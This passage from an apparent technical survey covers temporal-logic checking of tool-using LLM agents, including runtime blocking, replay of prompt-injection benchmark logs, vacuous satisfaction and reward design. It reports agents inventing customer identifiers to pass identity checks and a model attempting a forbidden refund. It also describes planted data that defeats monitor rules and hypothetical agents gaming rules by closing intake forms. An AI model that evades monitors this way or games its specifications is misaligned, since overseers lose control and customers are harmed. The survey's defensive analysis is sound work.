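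Part of the gain may still be specific to the training patterns, since the trained model solved 67.5% of tasks with familiar patterns and 46.2% of those with unseen ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so one can't attribute the whole gap to over-fitting. The unseen patterns were also partly familiar, because they involve loops and branches, as many of the training tasks do. Only one benchmark template had no counterpart in training, and on that template the share of correct answers rose from 13.3% to 46.7%.

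The constraints' contribution is also uncertain, because the reward combined compliance with correct answers and similarity to the correct run, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Elkoussy and Perez argue that the model can't have raised its score just by producing well-ordered but wrong runs, because all three parts of the reward improved together. This is weak evidence, since training rewarded all three. A model trained on compliance alone would have been a better test.

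Performance on one familiar pattern, a small nested loop, got much worse with training. The model solved six of seven tasks before training and one afterwards, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Inspection showed that the original model's runs were very short and met the constraints without carrying out the loop. The trained model attempted the whole loop and failed. Its lower score therefore reflects a fuller attempt at the task, although the result is no more useful.

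### Blocking a call before it happens

A monitor that receives each tool call before it runs can block any call that would complete a bad prefix. AgentLTL checks rules such as "a reply must eventually come" at the end of the run, when the monitor can reach a conclusive verdict.

Elkoussy and Perez tried two forms of blocking on the same 12 templates. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor stops a call that violates a constraint and sends the model the reason, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the monitor also blocks the repeated call, and it ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. The table shows changes relative to the runs without blocking, with correct answers in percentage points.

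| Model | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct answers, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.013 | −14.7 | +0.028 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.045 | −3.0 | −0.075 | −1.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.060 | −6.1 | −0.107 | −23.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.172 | +40.3 | +0.088 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.088 | −23.3 | +0.004 | −30.0 |
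| Gemma-4-26B | +0.100 | −2.5 | +0.006 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.271 | +23.0 | −0.066 | −23.1 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance in five of the seven models. The paper reports that it also raised accuracy by about two points on average, but that average is positive because of large gains in Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Accuracy fell in the other five models, so the paper's detailed figures don't support its claim that block-and-warn helped most models on both measures. Soft-block lowered accuracy in all seven.

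The models rarely repeated a call that the monitor had blocked. After a warning about overall order, they did so only about 1% of the time. Under block-and-warn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the procedure more closely but got far more answers wrong. This might be expected if many of its original departures from the prescribed order had been harmless. The interruptions themselves may also have caused errors.

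*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that aims to avoid this loss by helping the model find a permitted call. Agent-C has a small language for rules such as "before this call, that one must have succeeded", which it translates into first-order logic. While the model is writing a tool call, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) checks whether adding the call to the run would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back and has the model write something else. With open models, it can replace a single argument or tool name. With closed models, it asks for a whole new call, because the companies behind them don't reveal all the probabilities needed to replace only part of one.

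Agent-C's rules can also use data from the tools' records. In one test case, a customer wants to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent protected by DynaGuard, a language model that judges other models' outputs, looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking. Agent-C's rule requires that the customer has already passed an identity check and that the order belongs to them. In another case, a customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund despite a written instruction against it. Agent-C compared the two payment methods and blocked the refund.

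These cases come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Kamath and colleagues report the following results for their own system. "Utility" is the share of tasks the agent completes while obeying the policy.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
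| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The conformance is perfect by design, because Agent-C blocks every tool call that breaks a rule. This shows that the enforcement works, but it isn't evidence that the models have learned the policy. The enforcement also holds in untested conversations, because the solver checks every call regardless of what the customer writes. That guarantee applies only to the model and Agent-C together, and only to the rules as written. The utility figures are not guaranteed to carry over in the same way, because they measure how two models, since replaced by newer ones, performed on these tasks.

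### When blocking leaves almost nothing finished

*The Verifier Tax* (2026), a second study on τ-bench, reports much worse results. It compares an ordinary tool-calling agent with one that plans its steps and one whose actions also have to pass a policy check. The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The policy check intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

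The agents seldom recovered from a block. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks, but the rate was close to zero in complicated retail cases. Many of the unsafe successes came from what the study calls "integrity leaks", in which the model invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. A rule that only requires an authentication call before an account lookup doesn't prevent this, because the calls are in the right order. Agent-C's camera rule would be harder to evade, since it compares the result of the identity check with the recorded owner of the order.

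The 94% and 5% figures are shares of different things, one of actions and the other of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much blocking hurt the agents' performance. Measuring that requires comparing the same agents on the same tasks with and without blocking, as the AgentLTL experiment did. Dantas and colleagues classify the study's enforcement method as heuristic, not as temporal logic. The study is therefore evidence about what happens when a monitor stops an agent, regardless of the language the rules are written in.

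Agent-C avoided such a collapse with Qwen3-32B, another open model, whose utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call, which may explain much of the difference, but the models and rules differed too. Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that a refused call puts a model in a situation that was rare in its training, so one mistake leads to more. They note that none of the studies they reviewed tests this.

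### Replaying recorded attacks

Old logs can also be checked without running an agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using logs from two security benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless on its own but the chain ends in something harmful.

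The study used MonPoly, an existing monitor for a first-order temporal logic with time limits. A generic rule covered each of five kinds of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending information out and changing the settings of a device or system. Each rule required an approval earlier in the run. For deletions, with ◆ meaning "at some earlier point", it was

G(destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)).

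The rules flagged 347 of the STAC chains (71.8%). Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number. On AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues used runs of GPT-4o, now an old model. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%).

The false alarms occur because none of the AgentDojo logs contains an approval. Each run has only one user message, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. The condition ◆ approved(a) is therefore always false, and the rule forbids every deletion and every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. In τ-bench, where customers reply to the agent during the run, they found explicit permission before the first change in 52.5% of runs. But τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so they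 couldn't use it to measure how many the rules would catch.

Rules that referred to earlier data were better at separating attacks from normal work. One flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Another flagged an email only if the address had never appeared in a directory-style field, such as a contact or the sender of an earlier message.

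| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: any email sent | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking rates for normal work come from only 25 runs. But in the 700 normal banking runs across all the models in AgentDojo, the more precise rule removed 75 false alarms. It can't add any, because it flags only transfers that the less precise rule also flags.

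An attacker who knows the rule can defeat it. Planting one line that looked like an entry in the account data made 94% of the flagged banking runs pass. The office rule failed in 99% of cases. The repaired rule trusts a payee or address only if it was returned by a lookup the agent itself made. This stopped every tested attack without changing the number of detections or false alarms. The weak and repaired rules gave identical verdicts on clean logs, so ordinary test runs would not have revealed the difference.

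The rules can also over-fit to a set of logs. The researchers fixed their keyword lists before measuring anything, but later corrected two mistakes in them, which raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrections look reasonable, since one stopped the lists from treating read-only tools as payments or approvals. But the final figures come from the same logs that exposed the mistakes, so new logs would provide a fairer test.

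Replay also does not show how an agent would respond to being stopped. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, in principle early enough to intervene. The experience with blocking suggests that some agents, if blocked, would have looked for another route.

### How certain are these findings?

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system developed for medical evidence. Seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. One of the seven is the claim that runtime enforcement achieves perfect conformance, for which Agent-C is one of two sources. Another is the finding that agents under enforcement complete few tasks safely, which nobody has repeated on τ-bench.

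The two claims rated "Moderate" provide little evidence about whether temporal checking works. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark. The other is that language models write grammatically valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but a valid formula may not have the intended meaning.

The ratings may even be too high. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", but the reviewers started every claim at "High" because they argued that a benchmark with fixed tasks resembles a controlled study. They advise readers who disagree to lower each rating by one level. The selection of studies is also unreliable. A single reviewer chose the 38 studies, and when the team later repeated the search, they found only 13 of them. They also found ten earlier papers that all three screeners would have included. AgentLTL and the replay of AgentDojo and STAC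 are not among the 38.

Thirteen of the 38 studies use temporal logic, and only one models the agent's behaviour with probabilities. Most of the runtime systems check a single action or a few steps ahead. The review describes one tool, AgentProof, that checks every path through an agent's workflow before it runs. Of 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval for certain steps. AgentProof covers paths that no test had taken, but a developer must first define the workflow as a finite graph. An agent that chooses each step as it runs has no such graph, and finding no violations in its past logs does not guarantee that its future runs will comply.

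## Can an agent satisfy the formula and still miss what was meant?

A proof over all of an agent's runs shows that its behaviour on untested inputs satisfies the formula too. Whether the formula describes what its author wanted is a separate question. Let R be the set of all runs the agent can produce, ⟦φ⟧ the set of runs that satisfy φ, and I the set of runs the author would accept. A proof establishes R ⊆ ⟦φ⟧. The author wants R ⊆ I, which follows from the proof only if

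⟦φ⟧ ⊆ I.

Checking the agent against φ can't establish this inclusion, because I plays no part in the check.

### Closing the intake form

Suppose the support agent can edit the company's website and takes down the form customers use to write in, so no ticket ever arrives. The reply rule, G(ticket → F reply), then holds because its condition is never true, and the refund rule holds because nobody asks for money. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and a model checker would correctly report that both rules hold on every run. Refusals satisfied AgentLTL's grounding rule in the same way. A test suite would probably miss the form's removal, since test harnesses usually hand tickets straight to the agent.

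The agent has left no possible run in which a customer gets through. A single run can't reveal this fault, because a run without tickets could just be a quiet day. An LTL formula can't express it either, because the formula applies to each run separately.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs agents, credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem in temporal formulas in 2001 and giving an efficient way to detect it. Kupferman and Vardi then generalised the definition so that a formula holds vacuously if some part of it doesn't affect the outcome. To test a part, the checker replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the model again. If the agent satisfies the harder formula too, the part made no difference.

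| Formula | Replacement | Harder formula | An agent that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(ticket → F reply) | *F reply* by false | G ¬ticket | closes the intake form |
| G(ticket → F reply) | *ticket* by true | G F reply | sends form letters forever, whether or not anyone has written |
| (¬refund) W verify | *verify* by false | G ¬refund | never pays anybody |
| (¬refund) W verify | *¬refund* by false | verify | checks its own test account at start-up |

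The agent in the last row exploits the weakness noted earlier in the simple refund rule. It runs one identity check at position 0, on an account that belongs to nobody, and every later refund then satisfies the rule.

The check takes little computation. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying the security of chips, reproduces a theorem that the check needs at most about as many extra model-checking runs as the formula has symbols. When the harder formula fails, the checker returns a counterexample. This is the desired result, because the counterexample is an "interesting witness", a run in which the part did matter. For the reply rule, this is a run in which a ticket arrives and the agent answers it.

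A developer can therefore require such a run before accepting a proof. In HyperLTL, this extra requirement is ∃π. F ticket_π, "in some run, a ticket arrives". Adding F ticket to the LTL specification instead would be a mistake, because the agent would then fail on every day without a ticket.

Checking that at least one run contains a ticket is a weak test, because an agent that opens the form for a minute each year still passes. In a probabilistic model the developer can ask for more, such as P≥0.9[F≤1000 ticket], but choosing these numbers requires knowing how many tickets would arrive if the form stayed open. It is simpler to require that the form stay open, but someone has to think of that first. A vacuity warning also doesn't prove that the agent is gaming the specification, since an honest agent satisfies G ¬refund too if no refund ever falls due.

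Vacuity checking is a standard step in commercial model checkers, but *Bounded Loops* finds no equivalent for the hand-written commands and test suites that decide whether most agents have finished their work. For rules checked on logs, a crude substitute would be to report the pass rate along with the number of runs in which each rule's condition occurred.

### Making the assumptions false

Many requirements are only reasonable if the agent's surroundings cooperate. A support agent can't settle a claim if the customer never sends a receipt. The author might therefore write the specification as an implication from an assumption to a guarantee:

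G(ask → F receipt) → G(ticket → F reply),

where *ask* means that the agent requests a receipt and *receipt* that the customer sends one. An agent can satisfy this by asking for a receipt and then disabling the upload page. The assumption is now false, so the agent owes nobody a reply.

If the agent disables the page for every customer, vacuity detection exposes the problem, because no run contains an answered ticket in which the assumption also holds. But if it disables the page only for customers who write "urgent", a single other customer who sends a receipt and gets an answer provides the interesting witness, and no warning appears.

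Programs that construct strategies from such specifications regularly satisfy the formula and miss what was meant. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the outer columns, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that the obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often, which means it must keep moving out of the middle.

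The synthesis tool slugs found a winning strategy in which the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot wins without visiting the upper left. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage instead.

The specification in this example belongs to a class called GR(1), whose main part has the form

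(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

Engineers like this class because solving it takes time at most quadratic in the size of the game, much less than for LTL in general. Majumdar and colleagues keep the class but add a condition they call non-conflictingness. Every finite run the strategy can produce must have a continuation under that strategy in which the environment meets its liveness assumptions. The parked robot violates this condition because the obstacle cannot enter the corner in any continuation. The agent that disables the upload page for urgent customers also violates it, because the condition applies to every situation the agent can reach, whereas a vacuity check needs only one good run.

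The condition resembles the definition of a liveness property, except that the continuation must come from the strategy's own runs. Removing some of those runs can therefore violate the condition, even though the remaining runs are unchanged, so no additional LTL formula can replace it.

The new algorithm has the same worst-case growth as the usual one when both work on whole sets of states at a time, but in the experiments it was slower and produced larger strategies.

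| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm: states | Usual algorithm: time | Non-conflicting: states | Non-conflicting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

In all of these mazes, the usual algorithm's strategy blocked the obstacle, so the strategy was small partly because the robot avoided some of the work. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the comparison with an obstacle that could jump over the robot, which made the assumptions impossible to break. For the 3 × 20 maze, the usual strategy then had 3,926 states and the non-conflicting one had 6,000, but the new algorithm still took more than four times as long.

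This method constructs strategies, but a developer could apply the same condition to a trained policy in a finite model. It is enough to build the graph of reachable states and check that each assumed event remains reachable from every state in it.

Non-conflictingness only requires that the environment could still meet the assumptions made about it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the environment as "maximally flexible". If the obstacle has to recharge in the lower left corner before it can go anywhere else, a strategy may leave open only a path that the obstacle can't take. The support agent could also disable the upload page but accept receipts by registered post. The model contains a run in which a receipt arrives, but hardly any customer would send one that way.

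Choosing the assumption is also hard. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) describe a simplified hardware specification in which the system must eventually grant every request, but must not grant anything in the step after a cancellation. No system can satisfy this if the environment cancels at every step. Assuming that the environment never cancels solves the problem, but then a system could ignore cancellations. Assuming that there are infinitely many steps without a cancellation is better, but it restricts the environment even when nobody has made a request. Assuming that after every request there is eventually a step without a cancellation is too weak for a system that has to act before it reads its input, though it sounds right. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that there can be more than one weakest sufficient assumption, meaning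 one that restricts the environment no more than necessary.

### Propositions that record the wrong thing

A formula is evaluated only on labels. If *verify* means that the agent called the identity-check tool, an agent that calls the tool, ignores a failed result and pays will satisfy the refund rule on every run. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the agent called the tool before paying, while the rule was meant to ensure that the identity check had passed.

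Some labelling errors make a formula easier to satisfy and so let bad runs pass, while others make it harder to satisfy and cause false alarms. The effect depends on the mislabelled proposition's role in the formula.

| Proposition | Dangerous error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *verify* | true too often | the tool ran, but the customer failed the check |
| *refund* | true too seldom | the agent pays with a gift voucher, which the log lists as marketing |
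| *reply* | true too often | an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer |
| *ticket* | true too seldom | the agent files a complaint as spam before the system logs it |

Labelling errors that cause false alarms tend to get fixed, because someone investigates the alarm and finds the faulty label. Nobody investigates a pass, so over time most of the errors left in a labelling function will be the dangerous ones that hide violations.

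Labels recorded when the event didn't happen are easy to audit. If a developer draws 299 *verify* labels at random from the agent's runs and finds that the customer passed the check in every case, the zero-failure bound used earlier puts the share of wrong labels below 1% with 95% confidence. Missing labels are harder to find because the developer has to search the steps where nothing was recorded. For refunds, it is better to compare the log with the bank's statement, which lists every payment regardless of how the agent labeled it.

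A proposition based on records the agent can write, such as its own summary of the conversation, is only as reliable as the agent. It is therefore safer to take the label for *verify* from the identity service's record.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Now suppose that the form is open, customers can send receipts and every label is right. An agent that checks each customer's identity, pays whatever the customer asks for and then replies still satisfies both rules on every run, and no vacuity check or audit will find a problem. The author wanted the agent to pay only the refunds that were due but didn't write that into the rules.

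Specification writers leave out such requirements because a human employee wouldn't need to be told them. Nothing in the formula shows that a requirement is missing, and the vocabulary may have no way to express it. The vocabulary here, for example, has no term for the size of a refund.

### How often is the formula wrong?

Someone who knows what an agent should do may still write a formula that means something else. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how people misunderstand LTL. The research began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor the audience noticed, though the audience had some knowledge of the logic. The study tested students who had taken a course on logic and researchers who had used LTL before.

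| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always". For the support agent, this would turn the reply rule into ticket → F reply, which applies only to position 0. Run B from the first section, in which the agent answers one ticket and ignores the next, satisfies the shortened formula. When reading formulas, many participants also confused "until" with "weak until", including half of the 2021 students, who did so at least once.

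These percentages probably overstate the error rate for everyday formulas, because Greenman and colleagues reused the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions in an earlier round. Some English sentences were also ambiguous, and the researchers' 28% comes from only 58 answers. Still, the sentences were short and described a panel with three lights or a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight, both much simpler than a company's refund policy.

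Reading a finished formula to see whether it is good enough may be harder still. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each specification, written in signal temporal logic, constrained the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win (that is, whether ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ I), whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

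Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to give that answer, so most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

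Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees did not significantly affect accuracy. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. There were only 13 of them, and everyone was new to the task, so the study is weak evidence about engineers who have worked with one system for years. The bias towards approval is the more worrying result, because it hides the errors that a review should find. Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data.

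Developers can also ask a language model to write the specification. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Planetarium* for PDDL, a language for describing a starting situation and a goal so that a planning program can find a way from one to the other. The same goal can have many correct descriptions, so they wrote an algorithm that adds to each description all the facts its goal implies, then checks whether two descriptions match, ignoring the names of objects.

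When GPT-4o translated English descriptions without further training, 96.1% of its answers were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. So in about seven cases out of ten, a planner would have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues report that the best specially trained model on the same benchmark reached 34.2%.

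PDDL isn't a temporal logic, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures shouldn't be read as the error rate of a current model writing LTL. Dantas and colleagues found no study of open-ended subject matter in which fewer than 10% of temporal formulas had the wrong meaning. The large difference between the solvable and correct rates is likely to matter more in the long run than either rate, because a developer who checks only that the tools accept the specification will see only the higher rate.

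### Mutating the formula

An author who can't reliably judge a formula may still be able to judge a run. One can therefore change the formula slightly, look for a run that satisfies only one of the two versions, and ask the author whether that run should be allowed. Vacuity detection already makes one kind of change, and others are deleting an operator or swapping one for another.

| Rule | Alternative | Run on which they disagree | Rule's verdict | Alternative's verdict |
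|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(ticket → F reply) | ticket → F reply | ticket, reply, ticket, then nothing | violated | satisfied |
| (¬refund) W verify | (¬refund) U verify | ticket, reply, then nothing | satisfied | violated |
| (¬refund) W verify | the scoped version, with a check per ticket | ticket, verify, refund, reply, ticket, refund, reply | satisfied | violated |

The author can tell without using logic that the run in the top row is bad and the run in the middle row is fine, and both judgments confirm the original rule. In the bottom row, the second customer gets money without a check. An author who objects to this learns that the simple refund rule is too weak. However, the scoped version comes from a catalogue of patterns, and small random changes to the simple rule would probably not have produced it.

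### Testing how much a specification excludes

Another approach counts how much wrong behaviour the specification rejects. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proves that a program meets its specification, but it also accepts the specification "ensures true", which every program meets.

To measure a specification's strength, Huang and colleagues run the program on an input, record the output and replace that output with a different one. The program is deterministic, so it can never produce the altered output for that input, and an exact specification should reject it. One of their example programs returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Two specifications for this program both pass the verifier. The weaker one applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result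 to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result to be an element of the list.

| Input | True output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

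The weak specification scores 1 out of 4 and the stronger one 3 out of 4. The remaining failure shows that the stronger specification omits what should happen when the list is empty.

Existing reference specifications can also be weak. In another example, a program reports whether a name is in a list. The reference specification required the name to be in the list whenever the program reported a match, but did not require the program to report a match whenever the name was there. A program that always answered "not found" would therefore have met the specification, which rejected only two of eight altered outputs.

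Huang and colleagues used the score as part of the reward for training models to write specifications. On 232 programs not used in training, their largest model's specifications rejected 24.3% of the altered outputs, up from 18.2% before this training. GPT-5.1's specifications rejected 19.6%. The gain is useful, but the trained model's specifications still accepted most of the altered outputs. The score also needs to be used together with the verifier. When Huang and colleagues left the proof out of the reward for a smaller model, its specifications rejected more altered outputs, but fewer of the specifications were provable than before training.

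The same method works on the support agent's rules. Start from a good run, in which customer 17 files a ticket, passes the identity check, receives the 40 euros due and gets a reply. Then alter it:

| Alteration | Do the refund and reply rules reject it? |
|---|---|
| The refund comes before the check | yes |
| The reply never comes | yes |
| The money goes to customer 18 | no |
| The agent pays 400 euros | no |
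| The agent pays 40 euros twice | no |

The rules score 2 out of 5. AgentLTL's version of the refund rule, which requires a check of the same customer, would raise the score to 3. Adding G(refund → X(¬refund W ticket)), which forbids a second refund until a new ticket arrives, would raise it to 4. Only the wrong amount requires a new proposition.

Huang and colleagues say their score measures how closely a specification fits the program, not the programmer's intent. If the program had a bug and returned the last number instead of the largest, a specification would have to demand the last number to get a perfect score. A learned agent that is stochastic may also have several acceptable ways to handle a ticket, so an altered run isn't wrong merely because the agent didn't produce it. Someone has to think of each alteration and judge whether it is wrong.

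### Asking the author about runs

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate the choice of runs. Their program lists every LTLf formula up to a given size that is consistent with the answers the specification's author has given so far. It then finds a finite run on which the current best guess and another candidate differ, and the author judges whether that run is acceptable. Either answer rules out at least one of the two formulas, along with all others inconsistent with that answer. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program keeps only the current best guess without a question.

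In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The author wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

At one point, the program's candidate formula is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only that some delivery follow each pickup. The program therefore shows the author the run *pickup, pickup, deliver*. The author rejects it, and the next candidate is the correct formula. The program needed 16 labelled runs in total with a plain-English hint that the object should be delivered after a pickup, and 20 without the hint.

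The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared all rival formulas. Beyond ten initial runs, it needed 6.2 questions on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when the runs had to be feasible in a given environment. The largest set of candidates contained 5.1 million. This fits well with Siu and colleagues' recommendation to show people example runs and let them choose between specifications instead of approving one.

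But the author in these experiments was a simulation that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. The program permanently deletes every formula that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong answer removes the right formula. If a person had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each run, the chance of at least one error in 16 answers would be 56%. Asking the important questions twice would help, but the person would have to answer more questions.

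Roy and Huang guarantee success only if the target lies within the class of formulas they search, and that class uses a fixed list of propositions. If the author supplies *ticket*, *verify*, *refund* and *reply*, no question will concern the size of a refund. A developer can look for missing propositions by showing the author pairs of complete transcripts with identical labels, such as one where the agent pays the 40 euros due and one where it pays 400. If the author accepts one and rejects the other, no formula over the existing propositions can be right.

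## What happens when an agent is trained to satisfy the formula?

Most of the checks so far applied the formula to a finished agent. A developer can also reward the agent during training for satisfying the formula, as AgentLTL's fine-tuning did with its compliance score. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so the agent can learn to exploit any gap between the formula and its author's intent. It can also learn to exploit a gap between the formula and the reward, and such gaps have proved hard to avoid.

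### From a formula to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, but an LTL formula is either true or false of an entire infinite run. The standard solution is to translate the formula into an automaton. For the reply rule, G(ticket → F reply), two states are enough.

| Current state | On ticket | On reply | On anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | open | clear (accepting) | clear (accepting) |
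| open | open | clear (accepting) | open |

A run satisfies the formula exactly when it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. During training, a program runs the automaton alongside the environment, feeds the automaton the label of each step and rewards the agent for each accepting transition. The agent can base its actions on the states of both the automaton and the environment.

As in model checking, the automaton provides memory that the environment's state may lack. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices again and again. If the robot were rewarded for being in an office, it could stay in one forever. An automaton can track which visits are still due and accept only when the robot has been to both.

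However, the total reward depends on how often and how soon the automaton accepts, while the formula requires only that it accept infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two policies. A steady policy takes an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, a risky policy takes one at every step; otherwise, it never takes any. The steady policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. But if each accepting transition earns 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the steady policy's expected reward is about 9.6 and the risky policy's is 50. Raising γ doesn't change which policy earns more, because the steady policy's expected long-run average reward is 0.1 per step and the risky policy's is 0.5.

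### An early translation that failed

According to Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at this problem in 2014. They used Rabin automata because some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. Each pair has its own reward function, which gives a reward of R₊ for a transition in G, a penalty of R₋ for one in B, and 0 otherwise.

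Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also satisfies it with probability 1, provided the ratio R₋/R₊ is high enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues showed that the method can miss the best policy.

A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a support agent must eventually settle on one currency and keep paying refunds in it:

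(GF euro ∧ FG ¬dollar) ∨ (GF dollar ∧ FG ¬euro).

An automaton with a single state and two Rabin pairs, one for each half of the formula, accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. A coin toss at the start decides whether the company holds only euros or only dollars, and at each step the agent either pays or waits. An agent that always pays satisfies the formula with probability 1. But if the developer trains it with the euro pair's reward, each dollar payment incurs the penalty R₋, so the agent maximizes its reward in the dollar company by waiting forever. The dollar pair's reward makes it wait forever in the euro company. In both cases, the policy that maximizes reward satisfies the formula with probability only 1/2, whatever the discount factor and the penalty.

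A better automaton would fix this example with only one pair. It would store the last currency and put every switch of currency in B and every payment in G. But one pair isn't always enough, because for every number n there are properties that need n pairs.

### Rewards that are correct only in the limit

Hahn and colleagues switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which may make a nondeterministic choice at one point in the run and are deterministic afterwards. These automata can express every ω-regular property and have no rejecting transitions, so there are no penalties to balance. Each accepting transition ends the run in an artificial goal state with probability 1 − ζ; otherwise the run continues as before. The agent maximises its chance of reaching the goal. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, so the steady policy correctly scores 1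 and the risky one 0.5.

The new reward still gives undeserved credit to runs that take accepting transitions for a while and then stop. A run with n accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability 1 − ζⁿ. We can compare the risky policy with one that takes exactly ten accepting transitions and then none, and so never satisfies the formula.

| ζ | Score of the risky policy | Score of the policy that stops after ten | Policy the agent prefers |
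|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.65 | stops after ten |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.10 | risky |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 | risky |

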